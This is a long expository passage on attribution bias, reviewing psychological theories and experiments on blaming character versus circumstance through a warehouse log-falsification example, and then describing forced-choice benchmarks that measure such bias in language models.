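# Attribution bias when AI systems explain and evaluate human misconduct

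## Character, circumstance and blame

An attribution is an explanation of why a person acted in a certain way or why something happened. Social psychologists have studied attributions since the 1950s, and much of their work concerns a suspected error in which people explaining somebody else's wrongdoing often blame character and discount circumstance. Language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text to produce text, now explain and judge misconduct too. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, 2026) lists legal assistance, social services, mental health care and content moderation among the areas where a misplaced judgement does harm. A faulty moderation system, for instance, can treat a victim as the offender. Testing whether models make the same error as people requires a definition of it, and psychologists have offered several that differ somewhat.

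In a hypothetical case, a warehouse worker signs the safety log for a forklift brake inspection that never happened. His manager wanted a shipment out by noon and had told him to sign or lose his job. Two days later the brakes fail and the forklift breaks a colleague's leg.

A dispositional attribution explains the false entry by something lasting in the worker, such as dishonesty or indifference to other people's safety. A situational attribution explains it by his circumstances, such as the threat, the deadline and a family living on his wages. If he is simply dishonest, the firm has good reason to dismiss him and to screen the next applicant more carefully. If the threat explains the entry, the manager deserves much of the criticism, and the firm should stop managers from overruling inspections. Dismissing the worker would then only leave his replacement facing the same threat. Weiner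 (1985) observed in *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* that people who suffer a bad outcome tend to try to change whatever they think caused it, so a mistaken explanation leads to the wrong remedy.

### Person or situation

The division goes back to the psychologist Fritz Heider, who wrote in 1958 that common sense traces the result of an action to "factors within the person and factors within the environment". Harold Kelley proposed in 1967 that people choose between person and environment by looking at what the behaviour varies with. He identified three cues, which Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory in Psychology* illustrates with everyday examples. Consensus is how commonly other people act the same way in the same situation. Distinctiveness is how specific the person's behaviour is to that situation. Consistency is how regularly the person acts this way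 when the situation recurs.

Suppose the manager made the same threat to six workers and five of them, including this man, signed false entries. His timesheets are accurate, he never falsified a record under his previous manager, and he signs whenever this one threatens him. Consensus, distinctiveness and consistency are all high, which points to the situation. Now suppose that he alone signed, that he also pads his timesheets, and that he signs false entries every week. Consensus and distinctiveness are low while consistency stays high, which points to him. If he refused last month and signed today, consistency is low, and the explanation is probably something peculiar to the day.

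Someone reading an incident report usually has one act by one person and none of this information. They have to supply the missing cues themselves, above all by guessing what most people would do under such a threat, and their judgment of the person depends a good deal on that guess.

### Biases with similar names

Bertram Malle pointed out in *Attributions as behavior explanations* that "attribution" can mean either inferring a trait from behaviour or explaining the behaviour. People can infer a trait that plays no part in their explanation. If a worker makes a false entry under threat, for example, a coworker might explain the entry entirely by the threat and still think the worker is dishonest.

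Lee Ross coined the term "fundamental attribution error" in 1977 for a mistake people make when explaining behavior. If a man makes a false entry because he was threatened, a coworker who commits this error gives too little weight to the threat and too much to dishonesty when explaining the entry. Correspondence bias is a mistake in inferring traits. The coworker concludes that the man is dishonest even though the threat already explains what he did, much as readers in a 1967 experiment thought essay writers held opinions that a coin toss had assigned to them. Many writers use the two terms interchangeably, which is harmless in conversation but causes problems in measurement, because the same person can answer a question about causes differently from one about traits.

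In 1972, Edward Jones and Richard Nisbett claimed that people attribute their own actions to the situation and other people's to stable dispositions (quoted in Malle, Knobe and Nelson, *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior*). On this account, called the actor-observer asymmetry, the worker cites the threat and his coworkers cite his character. A 2006 meta-analysis largely failed to support the claim. Even where the asymmetry does appear, it doesn't show who is mistaken, and the coworkers could be right.

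In the group version of this error, which Thomas Pettigrew called the ultimate attribution error in 1979, people's explanations also depend on whether the person belongs to their own group. Permanent staff excuse another permanent employee's entry by pointing to the threat, but attribute an identical entry by an agency temp to the sort of people the agency sends. When the temp does something admirable, they attribute it to luck.

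Hostile attribution is an error about intent, and people can make it without holding any general view about character. For example, an inspector finds a blank line in a log and concludes that the man who left it wanted a colleague to get hurt, when he may have been tired and forgotten to fill it in.

Dispositional bias is a useful umbrella term for giving character more weight, and circumstance less, than the evidence warrants. The strength of this tendency varies between cultures. Calling a character judgement biased requires some standard for what the evidence supports.

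### Cause, responsibility and blame

Worn brake pads were one of several causes of the colleague's broken leg, but people don't blame brake pads. Shaver (1985), in *Attributions of Responsibility*, illustrated the distinction with tornadoes and bacteria, which cause damage without being responsible for it. Responsibility is the extent to which a person is answerable for an event, given their causal part, control and knowledge. Blame is moral criticism of the person after any justifications and excuses have been considered. A person can cause a death and not be blamed for it. Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) cite police marksmen who shot and killed a barrister but were not legally responsible, because they fired in reasonable defence of themselves or others.

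Weiner's contribution was to sort causes along three scales. Locus is whether the cause lies inside or outside the person. Stability is whether it lasts. In 1971 he and his colleagues used only these two, and filed ability, effort, task difficulty and luck in the four resulting cells. The third scale, controllability, came from the observation that effort and mood are both internal and both changeable, yet a person can decide to try harder and usually cannot decide to be in a better mood. The false log entry could have any of these causes:

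| Explanation of the false entry | Locus | Stability | Could the worker control it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| He is dishonest | Internal | Stable | Yes, in most people's eyes |
| He could not be bothered that morning | Internal | Unstable | Yes |
| He panicked | Internal | Unstable | Mostly not |
| He cannot read well enough to follow the checklist | Internal | Stable | No |
| The manager threatened him | External | Depends on the manager | No, though the manager could |

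People expect another false entry if they think the cause of the first is lasting (stability), but whether they blame the person depends mainly on whether he could have controlled the cause (controllability). Weiner (2018) reports that people typically assign neither blame nor responsibility for what a person could not control, and that they respond to such failures with sympathy and to controllable ones with anger. The man who cannot read the checklist has a failing as internal and as stable as dishonesty, yet hardly anyone would condemn him for it. A test that scores explanations only as internal or external therefore misses controllability, which matters most to moral judgment. A rating of "character" also tends to combine locus and stability, since, as Weiner conceded in 1985, people see most traits as both internal and lasting.

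Kelly Shaver's theory is closer to a checklist. Tomai and Forbus turned it into a computer program in *Using Qualitative Reasoning for the Attribution of Moral Responsibility* (2008), which lists the theory's five conditions in order: causality, intentionality, coercion, appreciation and foreknowledge.

In the technical sense used here, a cause is one of a set of conditions that together are enough to produce a result. The set would not be enough without it, but it is not enough by itself, and other sets could have produced the same result. The false entry was a cause in this sense. It could not have broken the leg by itself, but it was enough together with worn pads and a driver who trusted the log, and the leg could have broken in some quite different way.

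Mao and Gratch (2012), in *Modeling Social Causality and Responsibility Judgment in Multi-Agent Interactions*, separate intending an act from intending its outcome, and hold that intending the outcome matters more for responsibility. The worker meant to write the entry but did not mean to injure anybody. Coercion moves some or all of the responsibility to the person applying it, depending on its strength. Tomai and Forbus add the sensible limit that an order does not coerce someone who already intended to do what was ordered. If the worker had planned to skip the inspection before the manager threatened him, the threat excuses him very little.

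Appreciation is the capacity to understand that the outcome is wrong, and an adult warehouse worker has this capacity. Foreknowledge is what he knew about the likely result or, on some readings, should have known. He knew that nobody had checked the brakes.

An excuse denies responsibility by contesting one of its conditions, as in "I didn't know the pads were worn." A justification accepts responsibility but disputes the blame, as when someone claims to have killed in self-defence. The worker's plea that he had no real choice is a partial excuse. Yu and colleagues separate voluntariness (freedom from coercion or pressure) from controllability (the practical ability to prevent the harm). The threat reduced the worker's voluntariness, but it did not stop him from hanging a warning tag on the forklift after the manager had left.

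### Two routes to blame

Malle, Guglielmo and Monroe (2014), in *A Theory of Blame*, leave responsibility out of their account. They call it a "hopelessly equivocal" concept that researchers have used for causality, intention, obligation and blame itself. The complaint is fair, because a respondent who gives the worker six out of seven for responsibility might mean that he wrote the entry, that logs were his job, or that he ought to be ashamed.

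In their own theory, the path model, a perceiver first notices that an event broke a norm and decides that some agent caused it. The perceiver then judges whether the agent did so intentionally. If so, the perceiver considers the agent's reasons, which may justify the act or make it worse. If not, the perceiver considers whether the agent should have prevented the event and whether he could have.

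The warehouse case needs both routes. The false entry was deliberate, so blame for it depends on why he wrote it, and keeping a job under threat is a better reason than getting home early. The injury was unintended, so blame for it depends on whether he had a duty to keep the forklift off the floor and was able to do so. A judge who doesn't separate the two can treat the injury as deliberate because the entry was, or assume that the threat settles the question of blame for both.

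Malle's group tested the order of these steps by describing norm violations to people and letting them ask whatever they wanted. Participants asked who or what caused the event, then whether the person meant it, and, once they knew that the act was intentional, why the person did it. In a second version, the experimenters offered pieces of information, and people accepted the predicted kind most readily, even with two seconds to decide. In a further experiment, they told participants that "Eric broke Monica's arm", which most people take to be an accident. Participants were slower to revise their blame on learning Eric's reason for doing it than on learning whether he could have prevented it, as one would expect if they first had to reclassify the act as intentional. These are good results, though they come from the laboratory that developed the theory, and participants also asked many questions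 about background details and other people's involvement when events were unintentional.

In reply to the path model, Spellman argues in *Blame, Cause, and Counterfactuals* that judgements of cause and blame may influence each other. A reader already angry with the worker could come to see his signature as the cause of the injury and overlook the brake pads. Luck is a further complication. The entry would have been just as false if the brakes had held, yet Kupfer (2026), in *Mental states*, describes studies in which identical recklessness drew harsher blame when the harm was severe. Part of the effect arises because observers infer more carelessness from worse results, but part remains when researchers control for perceived negligence. Malle and colleagues are more sceptical and note that early findings of this kind were hard to replicate. Either way, a fair comparison of two judgements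 about the worker has to hold the injury constant.

In the path model, character is not a criterion for blame, but beliefs about it can lead people to assume in advance whether the criteria are met. Someone who already thinks the worker is reckless may not ask what his reasons were. Malle and colleagues regard such assumptions as an ordinary shortcut, limited by the requirement that people who blame in public be able to give grounds. *Cognitive Blame Is Socially Shaped*, a later paper on the theory, attributes this requirement to the harm that blaming can do to the critic and the community as well as the accused. "He's that sort of person" would be poor grounds for blaming the worker, and his knowledge that the brakes were unchecked would be much better.

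### When inferring character is correct

None of this makes it a mistake to infer character from behaviour. How much to infer is a question of probability, and Bayes' rule answers it:

P(dishonest | falsified) = P(falsified | dishonest) × P(dishonest) ÷ P(falsified)

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 warehouse workers are dishonest and the other 900 are honest. With no pressure on them, 60% of the dishonest workers and 5% of the honest ones falsify a log. That gives 60 dishonest falsifiers and 45 honest ones, so the probability that a falsifier is dishonest is 60/105, or 57%. Now suppose the manager threatens everyone, and 90% of the dishonest workers and 50% of the honest ones falsify a log. There are then 90 dishonest falsifiers and 450 honest ones, so the probability falls to 90/540, or 17%.

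On these figures, dispositional bias means giving the first answer in the second case. The observer sees a false entry and concludes that the man is probably dishonest, without adjusting for a threat that would have led half of the honest workers to make a false entry too.

Even under the threat, the false entry raises the probability that a worker is dishonest from 10% to 17%, so it remains some evidence of dishonesty. It would stop being evidence only if the threat made honest and dishonest workers equally likely to sign. An observer who answers 17% when there was no threat makes the opposite error and excuses a man despite the evidence against him. Refusing to sign is also evidence, in this case of honesty. Under the threat, 10 dishonest and 450 honest workers refuse, so a worker who refuses has only about a 2% probability of being dishonest.

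The result depends heavily on the assumption that 50% of honest workers would give in to the threat. If an observer believes that only 10% would, the same calculation gives 90 dishonest falsifiers and 90 honest ones, so the probability that a falsifier is dishonest is 50%. This observer has reasoned correctly from a poor estimate of how a threat affects ordinary people. An experimenter who sees only the final answer cannot tell a faulty inference from a faulty estimate. To call the answer wrong, the experimenter must know roughly how many people would have signed, which is Kelley's consensus cue expressed as a number.

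The probability that the worker is dishonest helps the firm decide whether to trust him with next month's log, but it doesn't settle how much he is to blame for signing. If he is honest and signed because of the threat, how much blame he deserves still depends on the coercion, what he knew and what alternatives he had.

### Explanations that fit neither box

Suppose the worker's friend explains the entry by saying, "He needed the rent money." A researcher sorting explanations into character and circumstance could classify this as character, because the need is his, or as circumstance, because the rent is due whatever he is like. Malle's objection to the whole scheme is that the sentence gives the worker's reason, which fits neither category.

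In their work on actors and observers, Malle and colleagues define a reason as a belief or desire in the light of which a person decided to act. Anyone who cites a reason assumes that the agent was aware of it and that the action made sense given what he wanted and believed. It is therefore nonsense to say that he signed because the manager would sack him, though he had no idea that she would. But "he signed because he is weak" makes sense even if he never thought, "I am weak, so I shall sign." Weakness is part of the background that produced his reasons, which Malle and colleagues call the causal history of those reasons. That background can also include situations, such as a workplace where everyone signs.

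Wording adds to the problem. "He thought she would sack him" and "She was going to sack him" give the same reason, but only the first uses a verb for his mental state. A scorer who sorts explanations into "person" and "situation" by their surface wording would put the first under the person and the second under the situation. A writer or language model that often uses phrases like "he thought" and "he wanted" would then seem harsher about character than one that omits them, even if both believe the same things about the worker. Knobe and Malle argue that the category of "person attributions" serves no useful purpose in comparing actors with observers.

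Scorers can avoid this problem by first checking whether an explanation gives a reason, and separating traits from situations only among the background factors. They can then safely count "he is dishonest" as dispositional and put "he needed the rent money" in a separate category for reasons. The content of a reason still matters for blame. Most people would judge needing money for drugs more harshly than needing it for rent, even though the two explanations have the same grammar. The problem is harder to fix in a forced-choice test, where respondents must pick or rate explanations written by the experimenter, because those who want to answer with a reason may not find one among the options.

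The objection does not apply to unintentional behaviour, which people do explain by citing plain causes. Malle and colleagues accept the older scheme for these cases, so it can still sort explanations of why the brakes failed or why a tired man forgot to write in the log. The objection also does not affect the Bayesian test, because comparing how likely the worker is to be dishonest with and without the threat does not require classifying explanations.

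## Experiments on people

Psychologists first measured dispositional bias by showing people the same behaviour with and without outside pressure, and recording how much the pressure changed their view of the person. Jones and Harris (1967), in *The Attribution of Attitudes*, did this with essays about Fidel Castro, whom most of their American students disliked. The researchers expected readers to discount an opinion that the writer was required to express, but readers discounted it only about halfway.

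### Essays written to order

Fifty-one students at Duke University read a political science exam answer of about 200 words, supposedly by a student at the University of North Carolina. The exam question, printed above the answer, required the writer to defend Castro's Cuba, required him to criticise it, or let him choose. These experiments did not use a coin toss to decide the side, although many retellings include one. Each reader then filled in a ten-item attitude scale as they thought the writer would, which gave a score from 10 (most hostile to Castro) to 70 (most favourable).

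Readers rated support for Castro at 59.6 for a student who had freely defended him and 44.1 for one who had been told to defend him, so they made some allowance for the instruction. But they gave a student who had been told to criticise him 22.9. If the exam question fully explained both assigned essays, neither was evidence of its writer's views, and the last two ratings should have been about equal.

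Jones and Harris worried that some readers had missed or disbelieved the instruction, so they repeated the experiment with 97 students, presenting the essay as the opening speech of a college debate, where people routinely argue for positions they reject. They also had some readers first write a speech for an assigned position, so that they would know what it was like. The results hardly changed. Readers rated the freedom of the debater who had to defend Castro at 2.08 on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom, so they had understood the constraint. A third experiment, with 121 men, used tape-recorded speeches on racial segregation by a speaker from Georgia or New Jersey. This time the speaker received a list of ready-made arguments, which made a fluent speech weaker evidence of conviction.

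| Topic and speaker | Side freely chosen (for, against) | Side assigned (for, against) | Gap when chosen | Gap when assigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Castro, exam answer | 59.6, 17.4 | 44.1, 22.9 | 42.2 | 21.2 |
| Castro, debate speech | 57.7, 22.9 | 41.3, 23.7 | 34.8 | 17.6 |
| Segregation, Northerner | 37.7, 90.1 | 59.7, 89.5 | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Segregation, Southerner | 28.9, 80.8 | 47.9, 73.2 | 51.9 | 25.3 |

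The segregation scale runs from 15 to 105, and higher scores mean more opposition to segregation. In every row, roughly half of the gap remained when the side was assigned.

It is harder to say whether half is too much. Jones and Harris thought it probably was, but they raised most of the objections themselves. The writer could have refused, and since nobody dictated his arguments, a competent defence of Castro might show that he had thought about the case before. They expected the gap to disappear if the writer had only read out somebody else's text. The guesses also can't be checked against a true score, because the experimenters invented the writers.

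Readers also disagreed a good deal, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, guesses about the student who was told to defend Castro varied far more than guesses about any of the others. Some readers took the essay almost at face value and others dismissed it almost entirely, so the mean of 44 doesn't describe either group well.

One lesser-known result is perhaps better evidence of a mistake. Some readers in the debate experiment saw a speech that hedged, although the adviser had told the debater to attack Castro. A debater who hedges when told to attack Castro reveals much more about his own opinion than one who defends Castro when told to. Readers nevertheless rated the two debaters' opinions about the same, at roughly 40 and 41.

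### The quiz game

Lee Ross, Teresa Amabile and Julia Steinmetz (1977) used a social role instead of an order. They randomly made one student in each pair the questioner and the other the contestant. The questioner wrote ten difficult general-knowledge questions that he or she could answer, and the contestant got about four of them right. Both then rated their own and each other's general knowledge, compared with that of other students, on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment, observers watched two actors re-enact a quiz and gave the same ratings.

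| Who gave the rating | Questioner's knowledge | Contestant's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Observers | 82 | 49 |
| Contestants | 67 | 41 |
| Questioners | 54 | 51 |

Observers had seen ten things the questioner knew, but none of the many things the questioner did not know. If the roles had been drawn the other way, the contestant would have looked knowledgeable instead. The questioners knew the gaps in their own knowledge, and they rated themselves and the contestants about the same. In a control condition, the questioners read out questions someone else had written. This removed their advantage and most of the difference between how contestants rated themselves and how they rated the questioners.

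*Social roles, social norms, and Self-presentation in the quiz effect* (1996), an Australian replication, offers modesty as an alternative explanation, since contestants may praise the questioner to be polite. This could account for some of the contestants' ratings, but not for those of the observers, who were not rating themselves and showed the largest gap.

The effect also has limits. In *The Correspondence Bias*, Russell (1992) ran the quiz with 100 students in four conditions, varying who had supplied the questions and how many the contestant answered correctly. The effect disappeared when the questions came from outside and the contestant got six right. Russell also asked the students how they had reached their ratings and found that they mostly used strategies that would normally be appropriate. *Attributional Errors and Gender Stereotypes* (Peturson, Cramer and Pomerleau, 2011) summarises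 a 2003 experiment by Bertram Gawronski in which people who had to consider the questions' difficulty thought better of contestants who missed hard questions than of those who missed easy ones. People can apparently take the situation into account when something draws their attention to it.

Peturson and colleagues played a staged quiz to 128 Canadian students and asked them to rate the quizmaster's knowledge from 1 to 5. When the questions were about football, a male quizmaster scored 3.41 and a female one 2.56, although both only supplied the answers to the questions they asked. When the questions were about women's footwear, the man scored 3.29 and the woman 3.23. The students did not rate the contestants, so the experiment does not measure whether listeners think quizmasters know more than contestants. But it suggests that listeners credited a man's performance to his knowledge more readily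 than a woman's to hers, at least on a subject they associated with men.

### Judging while distracted

*On Cognitive Busyness* (Gilbert, Pelham and Krull, 1988) proposes an explanation for why people fail to allow for a constraint they know about. In its account, an observer first works out what the person is doing (categorisation), then infers a matching trait (characterisation), and finally adjusts that inference for the situation (correction). A coworker reading the warehouse log would notice that the entry is false, conclude that the man is dishonest, and only then take the manager's threat into account. The paper argues that the first two steps take little effort and the third takes a lot, so distraction should disrupt the correction and leave the trait inference unchanged.

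In the first experiment, people watched silent film of a woman who looked anxious. Some learned that she was discussing embarrassing subjects, which would make almost anybody anxious. Observers with nothing else to do took this into account, but those under mental strain took her for an anxious person, according to Macmillan's *On Second Thought*. The observers under strain had to memorise the list of discussion topics while they watched, so they had the relevant information in mind and still did not use it.

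The second experiment again used assigned speeches. According to Carleton College's *Gilbert, Pelham, & Krull (1988)*, 63 students at the University of Texas listened to a speech for or against abortion. They knew that the experimenter had assigned the speaker's side at random and that the arguments came from two newspaper editorials. Half also expected to write their own speech afterwards, which gave them something else to think about. All the students then guessed the speaker's real attitude on a scale from 1 to 13, where higher scores meant more support for abortion.

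| Listeners | Speech for | Speech against | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attentive | 8.7 | 5.4 | 3.3 |
| Preoccupied | 10.6 | 4.2 | 6.4 |

The gap was nearly twice as large when listeners were preoccupied, but even attentive listeners showed a gap of 3.3 points. This fits the idea that people first attribute behavior to character and then adjust too little for the situation.

People may not always infer character first, however. Simply Psychology's *Fundamental Attribution Error* describes a 1993 experiment in which Douglas Krull asked people to judge the situation instead of the person, and they drew conclusions about the situation from the same behaviour. For example, an observer who wants to know how frightening an interview was will take the interviewee's fidgeting as evidence about the interview. So the quick inference seems to depend on the question people are asked, and an experimenter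 who asks "What kind of person is this?" is already helping to produce an answer about character.

### Obedience and accidents

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment is the classic study closest to the warehouse worker's case because, unlike the Castro essay and quiz studies, it involved behavior people could be blamed for. An experimenter instructed volunteers to give a man in the next room what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. In the standard version, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest level, 450 volts. When Milgram described the procedure to 14 Yale students, they predicted on average that about 1% of people would go that far.

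The students had only heard a description. In a study published in 1979, Günter Bierbrauer tested whether seeing the pressure would make a difference. His observers watched a re-enactment of a session in which the volunteer obeyed to the end, and then estimated how many other people would have done the same. They still guessed far too low, and apparently concluded that there was something unusual about the volunteer.

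This result is stronger evidence of observer error than the Castro essays because researchers had counted how many people obeyed. It also shows that the observers misestimated how most people would act, but not necessarily that they reasoned badly from that estimate.

Milgram's experiment became famous because its result surprised people. Psychologists have had less reason to publicise situations that affect behaviour no more than people expect. Bierbrauer showed that people underestimate the effect of Milgram's extraordinary situation, but this doesn't establish that they underestimate the effect of situations in general.

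Later experiments on blame have more mixed results. In *Influence of the Fundamental Attribution Error on Perceptions of Blame and Negligence* (2021), 360 people read about a hypothetical car accident. The researchers varied whether the reader or a stranger was driving, and whether the circumstances were favourable or unfavourable. When readers imagined themselves driving, how much they blamed the circumstances depended on whether the circumstances were favourable. When a stranger was driving, this made no reliable difference. That is half of what the fundamental attribution error predicts. The other half did not appear, because neither the driver's identity nor the circumstances significantly predicted how much readers blamed the driver's disposition.

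These readers neglected a stranger's circumstances without thinking any worse of the stranger's character, so when they failed to blame the road, they did not blame the driver more. A reader's general tendency to neglect situational constraints did help to predict dispositional blame. A second study, a mock civil trial with 212 participants, again found that this tendency mattered and extended the finding to judgements of negligence.

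Other work also points to differences between individuals. In six studies that Simply Psychology summarises, Genschow, Rigoni and Brass (2017) found that people who believed more strongly in free will leaned more towards dispositional explanations, and that people with a stronger bias towards such explanations punished others more harshly. If some people are much more prone to this bias than others, an average for "humans" hides that variation, and a language model could match the average without resembling many people.

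### The missing asymmetry

The accident study compared readers' views of their own driving with their views of a stranger's. Jones and Nisbett's actor-observer hypothesis predicts a general difference between how people explain their own behavior and how they explain other people's, and early evidence seemed to support it. Michael Storms reported in 1973 that the pattern reversed when people watched a videotape of themselves in a conversation, filmed from the other person's side.

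Bertram Malle's 2006 meta-analysis pooled 173 published studies of the actor-observer asymmetry, the hypothesis, found in textbooks for decades, that people tend to explain their own behavior by circumstances and other people's by character. The average effect was between −0.016 and 0.095 standard deviations, depending on how he scored the explanations. Psychologists usually call an effect of 0.2 small.

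The average combined two opposite patterns. For negative events, people cited circumstances more for themselves and character more for others. For positive events they did the reverse, taking credit for their own successes and attributing other people's to circumstances. This looks more like self-flattery than a general difference between how people explain their own behavior and how they explain other people's. The asymmetry also appeared when people explained hypothetical events, and when researchers coded explanations given in people's own words instead of using rating scales.

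Malle's result gives no reason to expect the asymmetry to be absent for misconduct, because misconduct is a negative event and most experiments on it use hypothetical vignettes. The result also doesn't refute the Castro or quiz results. Malle compared people explaining their own behavior with observers explaining it, and both groups could give character too much weight without differing. The meta-analysis does remove one popular argument for dispositional bias, that observers must be wrong about character because the people they observe explain themselves so differently.

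### Whether it is an error

Russell avoids the word "error" because proving one requires an accepted standard of correctness, which many attribution experiments lack. Walker, Smith and Vul went further in 2015, arguing that the classic findings look irrational only if the situation completely determines what people do. Real situations make behaviour more or less likely, and an observer is usually unsure how much. Some students who loathed Castro would have objected to the exam question or written a weak answer. A competent defence of him is therefore modest evidence of sympathy, even when the instructor required it, and a rational reader should judge a student assigned to defend Castro as somewhat more sympathetic to him than one assigned to criticise him.

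This argument seems partly right. After 1967 nobody should treat any gap above zero as proof of bias. But the preoccupied listeners in Texas are a problem for the argument. They knew the same facts about the assignment as the attentive listeners and had no more reason to be unsure of its force, yet their gap was nearly twice as large. Uncertainty about the situation can't explain this difference, which came from having a speech to write afterwards. A modeller who is free to choose how strong the observer thought the situation was can also make a wide range of answers look rational after the fact. The observer's estimate therefore needs to be measured separately and compared with what people actually do. Bierbrauer made that comparison and found that his observers' estimates were badly wrong.

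The psychologist David Funder raised a broader objection in 1987. He distinguished errors in laboratory tasks from mistakes about people in ordinary life. He called errors "an indispensable tool" for studying how judgement operates, but a habit that fails in an artificial task can still serve well elsewhere. Outside a rigged quiz, someone who can ask ten hard questions about history probably does know a lot of history. The warehouse case is closer to the rigged quiz than to ordinary life, because the manager's threat breaks the usual connection between what a man does and what he is like.

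Uhlmann, Pizarro and Diermeier (2015) defend judgements of character on different grounds. In their person-centred account, people make moral judgements largely to find out what someone is like, because they need to know whom to trust. An act matters partly as evidence of character, and a less harmful act can reveal more. In an earlier experiment by Tannenbaum, Uhlmann and Diermeier, people read about a man who discovered that his girlfriend was unfaithful and beat up either her or her cat. They thought that beating the woman was the worse act, but that the man who beat the cat was the worse person. A researcher would be wrong to treat their judgement of the man as a failed attempt to assess the act.

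That is a good reason not to count every remark about character as bias, but a particular remark can still be inaccurate. The threat weakens the false entry as evidence that the warehouse worker is dishonest, so somebody who wants to know whether he is trustworthy has, if anything, more reason to consider the threat. Judging character also answers only some of the questions that institutions ask. A firm deciding whom to put in charge of safety logs needs to know about character, but a disciplinary panel has to decide what this man deserves for this entry. Even an accurate verdict on what sort of man he is would not answer that question.

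### What a fair test needs

A fair test of any judge, human or machine, would use two versions of a case that differ only in the pressure on the person. In the warehouse case, the worker would make the same false entry, with the same knowledge of the brakes and the same injury to his colleague, once under threat and once not. The tester would measure how much the judgement changes. A harsh judge may condemn the worker severely in both versions and still make full allowance for the threat.

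Whether the change is large enough depends on how many people give in to that kind of pressure. Nobody knows that number for an invented warehouse, so at least some of the cases should come from situations in which researchers have counted, as Milgram did. Researchers should also ask the judge, "Out of 100 workers facing this threat, how many would sign?" They can then tell whether a judge who is sure the worker is dishonest has misjudged the threat, for example by answering "five", or has answered "fifty" and failed to use that estimate.

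In some of the cases, the right answer must be that the worker's character explains the misconduct. If every worker in the test has an excuse, a judge who always blames the circumstances will get a perfect score. The test needs a worker who falsifies logs every week without any pressure, and another who cites a threat that hardly anyone would have given in to. It also needs cases that differ only in the worker's sex or group, since a judge may make allowances for some people and not for others.

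A single scale from "character" to "circumstances" would have forced readers in the accident study to show a trade-off they did not make. Asking separately about the worker's traits, the causes of the entry and the blame he deserves avoids this problem. The judge should also be able to give the worker's reason in free text. Krull's result suggests varying the question too, so that some judges assess the man and others assess the threat.

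To compare people with a language model, researchers should give both the same cases in the same words, with the same choice of answers. The Castro essays and the quiz game make poor material because the model's training text probably includes both experiments and the conclusion psychologists drew from them. The human benchmark also varies. Listeners in Texas left a gap of 3.3 points when they were undistracted and 6.4 when they were distracted, so a model that left a gap of 5 would look more biased than the first group but less biased than the second.

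## Forced-choice tests of language models

In a forced-choice test, a language model reads a short account of an act or outcome and then picks or rates explanations that the experimenter has written. In a version of the warehouse case, the experimenter might ask why the worker signed the false entry and offer "He is dishonest" and "His manager threatened him." A program can score thousands of such answers without anyone interpreting them. With some models, the experimenter can also see the probability of every option. Several large studies of attribution in language models use this format, but they score the answers in different ways, and some of the scores have little to do with whether a model gives character too much weight.

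### Actor or observer

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models for 30 biases, including one they called the fundamental attribution error. The models included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3 Haiku. Newer models have since surpassed all of them, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

The researchers chose the biases that came up most often in management publications, so the cases concern managers. For each bias they wrote a template with gaps, which GPT-4o filled to suit 200 invented situations, such as a manager at a drug company deciding whether to proceed to the next stage of a clinical trial. Five versions of each situation gave 1,000 tests per bias.

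A test for this bias describes a controversial action twice, once with the model as the person who acted and once with the model observing somebody else. Both versions offer the same explanations, some citing character and some citing circumstances, and the model answers on a seven-point scale. The score is highest when the model attributes its own action to circumstances and the other person's action to character.

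In most of the 30 tests, the score is the difference between the two answers divided by the larger one. For example, on a scale from 1 (character entirely explains the action) to 7 (circumstances entirely explain it), a model that answers 6 as the actor and 3 as the observer scores (6 − 3) ÷ 6 = 0.5. Dividing by the larger answer gives the same gap a higher score when both answers are low. Answers of 2 and 1 also score 0.5, while answers of 7 and 6 score only 0.14.

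The 20 models averaged 0.10 for this bias on a scale from −1 to 1, which is a small effect, whatever the test measured. A program that answered at random scored 0.03. Individual models ranged from −0.02 (Llama 3.2 3B) to 0.23 (WizardLM-2 8x22B). By comparison, the average was 0.41 for the framing effect, in which the same figure gets a better rating when presented as a success rate than as a failure rate.

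Despite its label, the score measured the actor-observer asymmetry. A model that attributed every controversial action, including its own, to character would score zero, just as a fair judge would, and so would a model that excused everybody. A positive score would not be unique to machines, since Malle's meta-analysis found the asymmetry in people for negative or hypothetical events.

The evaluation tested self-serving bias separately by telling each model that it had succeeded or failed at a task and asking how far internal factors explained its performance. The average score was 0.21, about twice as high, but scores varied so much between models that the average isn't very informative. GPT-4o scored 0.59, for example, and GPT-4o mini scored 0.08.

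Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, came closer to measuring dispositional bias itself. They tested 45 models on eight biases, using scenarios written with psychologists. In one example, a highly qualified job candidate seems irritable and disengaged, and the interviewer can either ask whether something is wrong or conclude that the candidate is a poor fit. The second answer counts as biased. In such scenarios, phi-4 gave the biased answer about 51% of the time and the smaller Phi-3.5-mini about 62%. More detailed prompts reduced most of the eight biases but increased dispositional bias by up to 8.8%.

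These figures suggest that some models are quick to judge character, but the example shows that they are hard to interpret. An interviewer risks nothing by asking whether something is wrong, and might ask even while thinking the candidate is probably bad-tempered. The two options therefore differ in politeness and caution as well as in what they imply about character. The scoring also treats the character answer as the biased one, so a model that never drew a conclusion about anyone's character would get a perfect score.

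### Effort, ability, difficulty and luck

In *Talent or Luck?*, Raj, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) asked whether models explain the same outcome differently for different groups of people. They used the four causes from Weiner's early work: effort, ability, task difficulty and luck. They built 140,000 prompts from 400 templates, half describing successes and half failures, covering ten areas of life, including education, sport, healthcare and law.

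A typical prompt names a woman, gives her nationality, race or religion, and reports that she won a national maths competition. The model can answer that she practised for months, that she has a natural gift, that the questions were easy for her, or that she had recently studied the ones that came up. If she failed to qualify, the options are too little practice, trouble with mathematical concepts, unusually difficult questions, and bad luck with the topics. The main experiments used Aya-Expanse-8B, Qwen-32B and Llama-3.3-70B. The number before the B in each name is the model's size in billions of parameters.

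The researchers combined the probabilities of the four answers into one measure:

d = (effort + ability) − (difficulty + luck)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 50% to low effort, 20% to low ability, 20% to difficulty and 10% to bad luck as the cause of the woman's failure. Then d = (0.5 + 0.2) − (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.4. A positive d means the model assigns more probability to internal causes than to external ones, which amounts to credit after a success and criticism after a failure.

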